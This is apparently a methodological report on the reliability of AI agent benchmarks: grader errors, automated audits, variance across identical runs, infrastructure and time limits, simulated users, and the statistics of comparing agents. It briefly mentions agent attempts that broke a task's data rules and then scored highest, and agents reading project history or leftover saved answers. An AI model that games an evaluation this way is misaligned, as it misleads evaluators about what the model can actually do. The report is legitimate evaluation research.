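Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 10.4 to 22.0) and five were unclear. In one WebArena trial, the grader rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into broken search engines and tests designed to keep out bots. The sample from each benchmark is small, so WorkArena's true error rate could be as high as about 12 percent even though none of its sampled verdicts were wrong.

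The 15.3 percent is a share of recorded failures, whereas the false-rejection rate *r* is a share of true successes. Suppose an agent passes 40 trials and fails 60, and the grader rejected a correct outcome in 10.7 percent of the failures, as in the table. That is about 6 trials. If all 40 passes were deserved, the agent succeeded about 46 times, and *r* is about 14 percent. With 80 passes and 20 failures, the same 10.7 percent would make *r* less than 3 percent.

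### Can a language model do the auditing?

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The system, Auto Benchmark Audit, read each task's instruction, environment and grader, and reported any faults with supporting evidence. It found major faults in 25.7 percent of tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in AI safety.

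Such figures depend on the auditor's recall (the share of real faults it finds) and precision (the share of its findings that are real). The table compares Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard on three benchmarks with lists of known faults. ScienceAgentBench and BixBench both consist of scientific data analysis tasks. The first figure counts only exact matches with a known fault, and the figure in parentheses also counts partial matches.

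| Known faults | Auditor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 (21) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 67% (81%) | 58% (71%) |
| BixBench (24) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 63% (79%) | 50% (71%) |
| BixBench (24) | BenchGuard, best model | 54% (79%) | 39% (68%) |
| BixBench (24) | BenchGuard, five models | 83% (96%) | – |
| ScienceAgentBench (12) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83% (92%) | 41% (52%) |
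| ScienceAgentBench (12) | BenchGuard, same model | 83% (92%) | – (58%) |

The lists for Terminal-Bench 2 and BixBench come from repairs that people made without seeing the auditors' findings. The ScienceAgentBench list is a weaker test of recall because BenchGuard's own audit found its 12 faults, which the benchmark's authors then confirmed. The list therefore omits any fault that BenchGuard missed entirely.

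The precision figures are probably too low, because an auditor gets no credit for finding a real fault that is missing from the list. In one BixBench task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five of BenchGuard's models flagged this, though the experts who revised the task had missed it. When Wang and colleagues checked 56 of their system's major findings by hand, 73 percent were correct, or 91 percent counting partial matches. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor could also read transcripts, 23 of 25 findings were correct.

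These results allow a rough correction of the 25.7 percent. If 73 percent of the flags are correct, about 19 percent of tasks have a major fault that the system found. If it finds two thirds of such faults, the true share is about 28 percent. The total may therefore be roughly right even though many of the individual flags are wrong, so a person should check each one before anybody deletes a task. (The calculation treats findings as if they were tasks and combines error rates from different benchmarks.)

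People are worse than models at finding some kinds of fault in a task. Tu and colleagues found a ScienceAgentBench task whose instruction named one data file while the reference solution read another, and several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch. They think task writers overlook such faults because they know their own solution too well. The models were weaker on a field's conventions, and none identified the fault in a BixBench question with an ambiguous "frequency ratio".

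Running BenchGuard with five models on 50 BixBench tasks cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. It produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, for a person to sort through. That is still far less work than having six engineers study every task, and it lets the engineers concentrate on the findings that need their judgement.

### When reviewers disagree

OpenAI's two reviews of the same 286 tasks produced counts of broken tasks that differed by 49. Reviewers also disagreed in the study by Dong and colleagues. Among the 104 trials that all four reviewers judged, Claude Sonnet considered 7.7 percent of the failures wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each considered 13.5 percent wrong, and the other human group 20.2 percent. These trials were harder to judge than average because they included every case on which the models disagreed. Still, the published interval of 10.4 to 22.0 percent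 reflects only random variation in which trials were drawn, and different reviewers could also have changed the estimate.

Some disagreements between reviewers arise because one of them is mistaken, and a test can settle these. A reviewer who believes a grader rejects valid solutions can write a valid solution and run the grader on it. Other disagreements are about how much an agent should infer. A programmer who joins a project is expected to follow its naming habits, so one reviewer may think a task can fairly require an unstated name if the surrounding code suggests it, while another may call the task broken. The number of broken tasks then depends on the standard chosen, and averaging the reviewers' counts would hide that choice.

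When reviewers disagree about which tasks are broken, evaluators can check whether the disagreement matters by scoring the agents three times: on all tasks, without the tasks every reviewer considers broken, and without the tasks at least one reviewer considers broken. If one agent leads by a similar margin each time, the disagreement doesn't affect the comparison. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish such evidence, including its audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset.

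Agreement can be misleading too. For every one of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the engineers' most common label was something other than "not broken". The filter may have been very accurate, but the engineers reviewed only tasks it had flagged, and people who expect faults tend to find them. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without identifying them, would have shown how often the engineers called an ordinary task broken.

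### Why auditing only failures raises scores

Auditing only the recorded failures can reveal false rejections but not false acceptances. Each correction turns a failure into a pass or removes a failed trial from the total, so it can raise the agent's score but never lower it.

Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, for a score of 80 percent. An auditor reads 50 of the 100 failures and finds that 8 of them, or 16 percent, were really successes. Applying that rate to all 100 failures adds 16 passes and raises the score to 83.2 percent. The auditor then reads 50 of the 400 passes and finds that 3, or 6 percent, were undeserved. Applying that rate to all 400 passes removes about 24 and lowers the score to 78.4 percent, so auditing only the failures moved the score in the wrong direction.

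If an agent passes a share *s* of its trials and a share *g* of those passes is undeserved, auditing only the failures leaves the score too high by *s* × *g*. If *g* stays the same, this error grows as agents improve, while the number of failures left to correct shrinks.

Wang and colleagues report that removing the tasks their system flagged raised average performance by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2. A higher score after an audit is weak evidence that the audit was right, because removing sound but difficult tasks would also raise the average.

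In a balanced audit, the auditor draws random samples of both passes and failures for each agent, including trials on tasks that look normal. The reviewers shouldn't know the grader's verdict. The two samples can differ in size. In the example, the 50 passes contribute an uncertainty of about 2.5 points to the corrected score and the 50 failures only 0.7, because there are four times as many passes to correct. The best way to divide 100 transcripts would be about 72 passes and 28 failures. The auditor can also search for suspicious passes, such as those in which the agent opened the project's history, but should leave them out of the estimated error rate because they aren't a random sample.

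None of the four audits meets this standard. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, and acknowledge that they can't estimate false acceptances. The SWE-bench Verified audit selected tasks that o3 often failed. Its separate test for memorised solutions covered all 500 tasks but did not check whether passing code was correct. The SWE-Bench Pro audit came closer because its filter screened all 731 tasks and looked for tests that accept incomplete fixes, though the engineers saw only the tasks it flagged. Auto Benchmark Audit came closest in its choice of tasks, since it read them regardless of whether agents had passed. It also looked for graders that were too lenient as well as too strict. But it counts faulty tasks, and we can't tell from that count how many verdicts are wrong.

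A smaller audit of SWE-Bench Pro examined both the solutions that the graders accepted and those they rejected. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran 10 agent configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. The benchmark's graders had accepted 8.5 percent of the wrong solutions and rejected 24 percent of the correct ones. With these error rates, 1 − *r* − *a* is 0.675, so a true 10-point difference between two agents would appear as less than 7 points. An agent that truly succeeded 60 percent of the time would score 49 percent. Thirty tasks are too few for precise estimates, and the judge may also have made mistakes. Datacurve also has an interest in the result because it offers a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of only 0.3 and 1.1 percent.

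## Measuring how much a score varies between identical runs

An agent's score can change between identical runs even when the tasks and graders are sound. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.3-Codex that attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 on five consecutive days. It solved 76, 80, 72, 72 and 76 tasks, so its score ranged from 80.9 to 89.9 percent. A second agent, with the newer GPT-5.5 in the same harness, averaged 86.5 percent over five runs, two points more than the first. If each agent had been run only once, the one with the older model would have won in 4 of the 25 possible pairings and tied in 7.

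### Why identical runs diverge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should produce the same output.

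Identical runs can differ even at temperature 0, because computers round the numbers they add, and the total can then depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which it adds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the causes of variation at temperature 0, along with the way processors schedule their work. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable. Many evaluators can't use temperature 0, because providers don't let users set the temperature of reasoning models.

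One changed token can alter everything an agent does afterwards, because the model chooses each token based on all the text so far, and a different command returns different output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django. An agent built on Qwen3-32B had to change a class called `Paginator` so that programs could loop over its pages directly. Two trials at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. From token 94, the agent wrote in the first trial that it would search for the class, and in the second that it would check Django's source code. In the first trial, its opening command searched a single file, and it later put the new method in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. In the second, its opening command searched a whole directory, and it studied more of the code and solved the task.

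The environment can also make identical runs diverge. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on OSWorld at temperature 0, using software whose results don't depend on the batch. One of them, a Qwen model, succeeded in 29.3 percent of trials but solved only 16.6 percent of tasks in all three trials. Since this setup removed the model's randomness, the variation presumably came from the desktop, where a window might open a moment later in one trial than in another.

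Unclear instructions also contribute to the variation between runs. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grader required, the share that GPT-5 solved in all three trials rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. Average success also rose, from 57.6 to 68.1 percent, so part of that gain came from the tasks becoming easier rather than from better consistency.

### 60,000 trials on SWE-bench Verified

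Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, for a total of 12 configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which gave 60,000 trials. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs. The usual temperature is the one the model's developers recommend.

| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
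|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B at its usual temperature in R2E-Gym scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. If a developer changed the agent and its score rose by three points in a single run, the rise could easily be due to chance.

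Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs, and in four of them it went up. Those increases may mean little, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. Temperature 0 did delay the first difference between trials. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position moved from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in the transcript. The same setting lowered this agent's score by 11 points. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for precision may not gain any, and may measure a weaker agent than the one people will use.

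### Do stronger agents vary less?

The best of these agents solved 64 percent of the tasks, well below what leading models now achieve. Some newer agents get nearly identical results from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. With partial credit, the model scored 91.6 percent in four runs and 87.6 percent in the other. It fully solved 42 tasks in every run and six in none. It failed the remaining two tasks once each, both in the same run, which accounts for the whole difference in score.

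The standard deviation was 1.8 points, as large as any in the table above, mostly because the suite was small. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so two more failures lower the score by four. With 500 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points, smaller by a factor of √10.

Even a strong agent's scores vary more between runs when the tasks are harder for it. In *VISTA* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 99 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points over three runs. On GameWorld, another set of games, it succeeded about 63 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes that results vary most at the edge of an agent's ability, since every run succeeds on much easier tasks and fails on much harder ones. For a pass-or-fail task with success probability *p*,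 this follows from the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Better models therefore make an old suite less noisy, but the noise returns when developers replace it with one that challenges those models. This pattern may not hold within a single benchmark, however. Rabanser and colleagues expected medium-difficulty questions to be the least consistent on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty.

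On a single task, scores can vary more between identical runs than between agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays and scored each result by its AUC. They paired three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The average AUCs of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within one pairing was 0.0107. When they compared two pairings that used the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead between 28 and 44 percent of the time.

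A suite's score is an average over many tasks, so it varies less between runs than the result on any one task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, ran eight agents three times each. An agent's result on a given task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, while those with similar scores swapped places. Agents whose scores are far apart can still be compared despite noise of this size.

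### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also show how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. Suppose an agent makes *n* trials at a task and *c* of them succeed. The estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The first formula gives the share of those choices that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. Averaging either share over all tasks gives the figure for the suite.

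If an agent attempts the refund task ten times and succeeds seven times, there are 120 ways to choose three of its trials. Only one choice consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2 percent. There are 35 choices with three successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2 percent. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 would give 34.3 percent. That estimate is too high on average, because cubing magnifies upward errors in the observed rate more than downward ones.

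Two hypothetical agents attempt the same suite of 100 tasks. Agent A succeeds in seven of ten trials on every task. Agent B succeeds in every trial on 70 tasks and fails every trial on the other 30.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 99.2% | 29.2% | 4.8 points |
| Agent B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The last column comes from the same counts. A task's result has variance *p* − *p*². Averaged over tasks, *p* is pass@1 and *p*² is pass^2. For *N* tasks with independent trials, the standard deviation of a run's score is therefore:

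√((pass@1 − pass^2) / *N*)

For agent A, pass^2 is 21/45, or 46.7 percent, and the formula gives √(0.233/100), which is 4.8 points.

Real agents lie between these extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness on OSWorld and found that pass@10 was about 78 percent and pass^10 about 36 percent. For GPT-6 Astra's five runs in *cua-speedrun*, pass@5 was 88 percent and pass^5 was 84 percent. The two studies used different task sets and numbers of trials, but that would hardly explain why the gap was 42 points in the first study and 4 in the second.

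### A fault in the agent or an error in the measurement?

Rabanser and colleagues regard inconsistency as a fault in the agent. They borrow the idea from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers require critical software to respond the same way every time. Agents A and B both succeed 70 percent of the time, but they are very different for a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds unsupervised. Agent B always fails on the same kinds of request, so the shop can learn to send those to its staff, but it can't do this with agent A, which might fail on any request.

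Bjarnason and colleagues are more concerned with the error that inconsistency introduces when people compare agents. For someone who wants to know which of two models has the higher success rate, the variation is noise, and averaging over several runs reduces it. But averaging doesn't make the agent more consistent. After a hundred runs, the evaluator would know agent A's 70 percent success rate very precisely, and its pass^3 would still be far below agent B's. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k beside the average.

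Inconsistency can be useful if someone can check the results and keep the best one, which isn't possible when an agent sends money. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that keeping the best of three attempts at the flight-delay program would raise the median AUC by 0.0081, although three attempts were far too few to rank the agents. They first excluded attempts that broke the task's rules about data. The seven highest scores among the 312 runs all came from such attempts, so a team that chose by score alone would often have picked one of them.

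Rabanser and colleagues summarise consistency in one number, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 when every task always gives the same result and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time on every task. They applied it to 15 models released between 2024 and 2026, with five trials per task, and found only modest consistency even in the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the measure means little without the success rate. It also overstates consistency when there are few trials. With five trials per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, although the true value is 0.

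Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, prefer the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, each attempted 64 times, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded 44.2 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.63. The paper calls GPT-5's results more consistent, but GPT-5's score on those questions would vary more from run to run. The average variance per question due to repeated trials is *p*(1 − *p*) times one minus the correlation, where *p* is the success rate. Over 26 questions, this gives the score a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5. GPT-4o's score varies less because it fails so often. An evaluator who wants to know the size of the noise should calculate the standard deviation.

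### Memory and processor limits

Part of the variation comes from the computers that run the evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model, were causing as many as 6 percent of tasks to fail.

The benchmark specifies how much memory and processing power each task should have. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task that amount and shut down any task environment that exceeded it, so a brief spike in memory use could end a trial that was going well. The leaderboard ran on a system that allowed such spikes.

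Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent at three times the specification and 0.5 percent without a limit. Between strict enforcement and three times the specification, the score varied no more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.40), since most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level the score rose, and without a limit it was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement.

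Fewer crashes can't fully explain the last part of the increase. Between three times the specification and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so more than half of the gain would remain even if every avoided crash had become a success. That remainder came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests. In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical network. Some models first install a full set of data science tools, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory.

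Headroom up to about three times the specification therefore removed accidental crashes without changing the test much. Beyond that, agents that use a lot of memory began to have an advantage. Both kinds of test are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount and a higher maximum for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would produce. The threefold figure applies to this benchmark, and the result doesn't prove that the extra headroom had no effect, since scores across the moderate settings still varied by almost 2 points.

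The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. When Anthropic ran 227 of these tasks ten times each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times as much memory. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but it didn't measure this. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless both agents ran under the same documented settings.

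Cosmetic changes to the interface can also affect how consistently an agent succeeds. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made such changes to the OSWorld desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three trials fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. Kimi 2.5 was hardly affected.

### Time limits

A slow connection or a busy server uses up time the agent could have spent on the task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that running several Terminal-Bench trials at once divides the network bandwidth between them, so software takes longer to download and less time remains for the task. Removing the memory and time limits raised scores by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that kept timing out under the limits. The same problem may have affected the five runs by Ren and colleagues. The run with the most interrupted trials (14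 of 89) tied for the lowest score, and the run with the fewest (4) had the highest. Most of the interruptions were timeouts.

Time limits can also make one harness look much more capable than another. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex harness with Terminus-2, a simpler one, on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With 32 times as much time, most of that gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed. At the standard limit, more than half of all failed trials ran out of time, and the share ranged from 18 percent in Google's Gemini CLI to 68 percent in Claude Code.

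Speed is worth measuring if users will be waiting for the result. But a reader who sees only the scores at the standard time limit would probably conclude that agents in Terminus-2 couldn't solve the tasks, when many of them just needed more time. Buchanan and colleagues left trials in which the infrastructure failed, about 27 percent of the total, out of their breakdown of failures. If such failures were more common on long tasks or with certain harnesses, the shares in the breakdown could be somewhat off.

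Evaluators can test the effect of a shorter time limit without running new trials. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored finished trials under 17 lower time limits, counting a correct answer as a failure if it arrived too late. This method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way with less time. That assumption is false for the agent that Ren and colleagues built, because its harness shows the model how much time is left so that the model can change its plans. Testing a longer limit always requires new trials.

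### Leftover state and simulated users

Trials are independent only if nothing passes from one to the next. A file left behind by an earlier trial might contain the answer, as did the saved history Claude read in some of Anthropic's internal tests. A full disk or a crashed database might make a series of trials fail together. In either case, the formula for the standard deviation is no longer valid. Shared faults usually make scores vary more between runs than the formula predicts, while a leftover answer can make an agent look perfectly consistent. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every attempt its own container, a sealed environment with its own files, and *cua-speedrun* starts every task from a fresh state. These precautions prevent the problem but don't show how large it would have been.

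A simulated customer's replies differ from trial to trial, just as the agent's do. More trials average out those differences, but not the bias from the choice of model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on a set of retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. Three of the models gave similar success rates, between about 67 and 71 percent. But the agent's success rate changed by nearly 9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer instead of Sonnet 3.7.

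The effect is sometimes smaller. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, reports that a GPT-5.5 agent's score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the models used to simulate the user, and describes this variation as minimal. A manual check found errors in only 4 of 312 simulated replies. Still, the agent scored 39.2 percent with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 percent with GPT-5, a gap larger than many of the differences that evaluations are meant to detect.

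Simulated users can agree with one another without behaving like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. Using such uniform, patient simulated users probably makes a score less noisy but moves it further from what real customers would experience.

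A simulator can also favour one of the agents. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately made a simulated user give one agent kinder feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the four existing methods for checking simulators detected the bias.

### Measuring the noise in an evaluation

An evaluator can measure most of these effects by repeating an unchanged agent and then changing one setting at a time.

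1. **Fix and record the settings.** These include the versions of the model and harness, the temperature, the memory and time limits, the number of trials running at once, and the model that plays the user. The company hosting a model can change it without notice, so spreading the runs over several days shows what an outside user would experience.
2. **Run the whole suite several times.** Sediqin and colleagues use five repeats, which is enough for a first look. The number needed for a comparison depends on the size of the difference. Every trial should start from a fresh environment, and shuffling the order of the tasks makes it easier to notice if later trials benefit from earlier ones.
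3. **Separate infrastructure failures from the agent's own.** Sediqin and colleagues look for signs such as exhausted credit, a crashed environment or a trial with no tool calls, and leave those trials out. The evaluator should write the rule before seeing the scores, because some cases are debatable. An agent that runs out of memory while installing a huge package may have made a poor choice. It is also worth reporting how many trials the rule removed.
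4. **Calculate the standard deviation, then compare it with the formula.** If the scores vary much more than √((pass@1 − pass^2)/*N*), trials in the same run probably share a cause, such as an outage or leftover files. With only five runs, the standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so a small excess means nothing.
5. **Change one setting and repeat.** The evaluator might double the time limit, halve the number of parallel trials or replace the simulated user. Regrading the saved outcomes, with no new trials, shows how much of the noise comes from the grader.

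Suppose an agent scores 62, 58, 65, 60 and 60 percent on a suite of 100 tasks. The average is 61 percent and the standard deviation is 2.6 points. If pass^2 is 54 percent, the formula also gives √(0.07/100), or 2.6 points, so there is no sign of a shared cause. The evaluator then doubles the time limit, and five new runs average 66 percent with a similar spread. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.6 × √(2/5), or about 1.7 points, so the 5-point increase is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. When the evaluator instead keeps the original time limit and changes the simulated user, the average goes from 61 to 62 percent. That difference is well within the noise, but the change could still have a real effect of 2 or 3 points.

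How an evaluator should handle a setting that affects the score depends on how people will use the agent. If they will always give it an hour, the evaluator can fix the time limit at an hour and publish it with the score. If the agent will serve customers, who differ from one another, it makes more sense to test it with several simulated customers and report how much the score changes between them.

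## Deciding how many tasks and trials a comparison needs

Suppose agent B scores four points more than agent A on a suite of 100 customer requests. Before asking whether chance could explain the lead, the evaluator has to decide whether the comparison is about these tasks only or about tasks like them. If customers never make any other requests, only variation between trials matters. More often, the 100 requests are a sample of the thousands that customers will send, so the evaluator also has to account for variation from which tasks ended up in the suite.

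*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

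*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Each model gives the same answers every time it is run, so B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But another 100 questions of the same kind would typically change either count by about five, so B may not be better on questions of this kind in general.

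### The variance of a score

An agent's chance of success differs from task to task. The variance of those chances is the between-task variance, σ_b². The agent's results also vary from trial to trial on the same task, and the average of that variation over tasks is the within-task variance, σ_w². If the agent attempts *N* independently chosen tasks *m* times each, the variance of its score is:

variance = σ_b²/*N* + σ_w²/(*Nm*)

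Extra trials on a task give no information about other tasks, so *m* divides only the second term. The first term disappears for the first question, which is about these tasks alone.

In a hypothetical example, an agent passes 60 percent of its trials, with a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.09. These add up to 0.24, the variance of any pass-or-fail result with a 60 percent pass rate (0.6 × 0.4). An evaluator can estimate both from repeated runs. The within-task variance is pass@1 − pass^2 (here 0.60 − 0.51), and the between-task variance is pass^2 − (pass@1)² (here 0.51 − 0.36). The table gives the standard error of the score, in percentage points.

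| Tasks | Trials per task | On these tasks | On tasks like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a single run on 100 tasks puts the agent's success rate on similar tasks between 50 and 70 percent. More trials on those tasks cannot bring the standard error below 3.9 points, but adding a second set of 100 tasks lowers it to 3.5.

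### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If the two agents had attempted different tasks, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 × √2, or 6.9 points. When both attempt the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect of task difficulty. A paired comparison therefore averages the per-task differences between the agents' scores, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √*N*.

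If B is better than A by the same amount on every task, the between-task variance cancels completely. Only the trial variation of the two agents remains, because it is independent between them. The standard error falls to √(2 × 0.09/100), or 4.2 points.

Real agents don't differ equally on every task. One that already solves a task every time can't improve on it, for instance. If ω² is the variance of the true gap from task to task, the variance of the measured difference is:

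variance = (ω² + 2σ_w²/*m*)/*N*

The next table compares the standard errors for 100 tasks. In the middle row, the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, so ω² is 0.04.

| Comparison | 1 trial per task | 5 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each agent | 6.9 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Same tasks, gap varies by 20 points | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Same tasks, same gap on each | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0 |

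The bottom row also applies when the comparison is only about these tasks, however much the gap varies, because a fixed set of tasks adds no sampling variation.

Much current practice comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which treats an evaluation's questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Miller derives standard errors from that assumption, along with formulas for comparing two models and planning the size of an evaluation. The recommendations, summarised in Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, include analysing paired differences and generating several answers to each question. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an example of Miller's in which the extra answers reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

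Some of the advice applies only to simple question answering. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, an evaluator can eliminate trial variation by using the probability the model assigns to the correct letter as the score. An agent's success depends on a long series of actions, so no single probability is available, and the evaluator has to run more trials.

### Which kind of noise is larger?

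Miller recommended averaging over several answers, but it was unclear how much this would help in practice. Wang measured this on many evaluations, using millions of results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For every pair of models with similar scores, Wang calculated the prediction noise (the variation between answers to the same question) and the data noise (the variation from the choice of questions).

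In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, its standard error was about twice as large. Averaging over many answers to each problem can therefore make a paired comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50 percent had to differ by about 12 points for an unpaired test on single answers to find a significant difference. Pairing or averaging alone reduced that to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

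The effect was even larger when Wang compared two closely related models, from training runs that had started from the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions from each training run.

Wang also found that in a paired comparison with one trial per task, the total standard error of the difference between two similar agents is roughly the standard error of one agent's score, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For the invented agent this gives 4.9 points, close to the 4.7 in the middle row of the table. Readers can apply the rule to published scores. For example, if two agents each score about 80 percent in a single run on a suite of 500 tasks, they need to be about 3.5 points apart for the difference to be significant.

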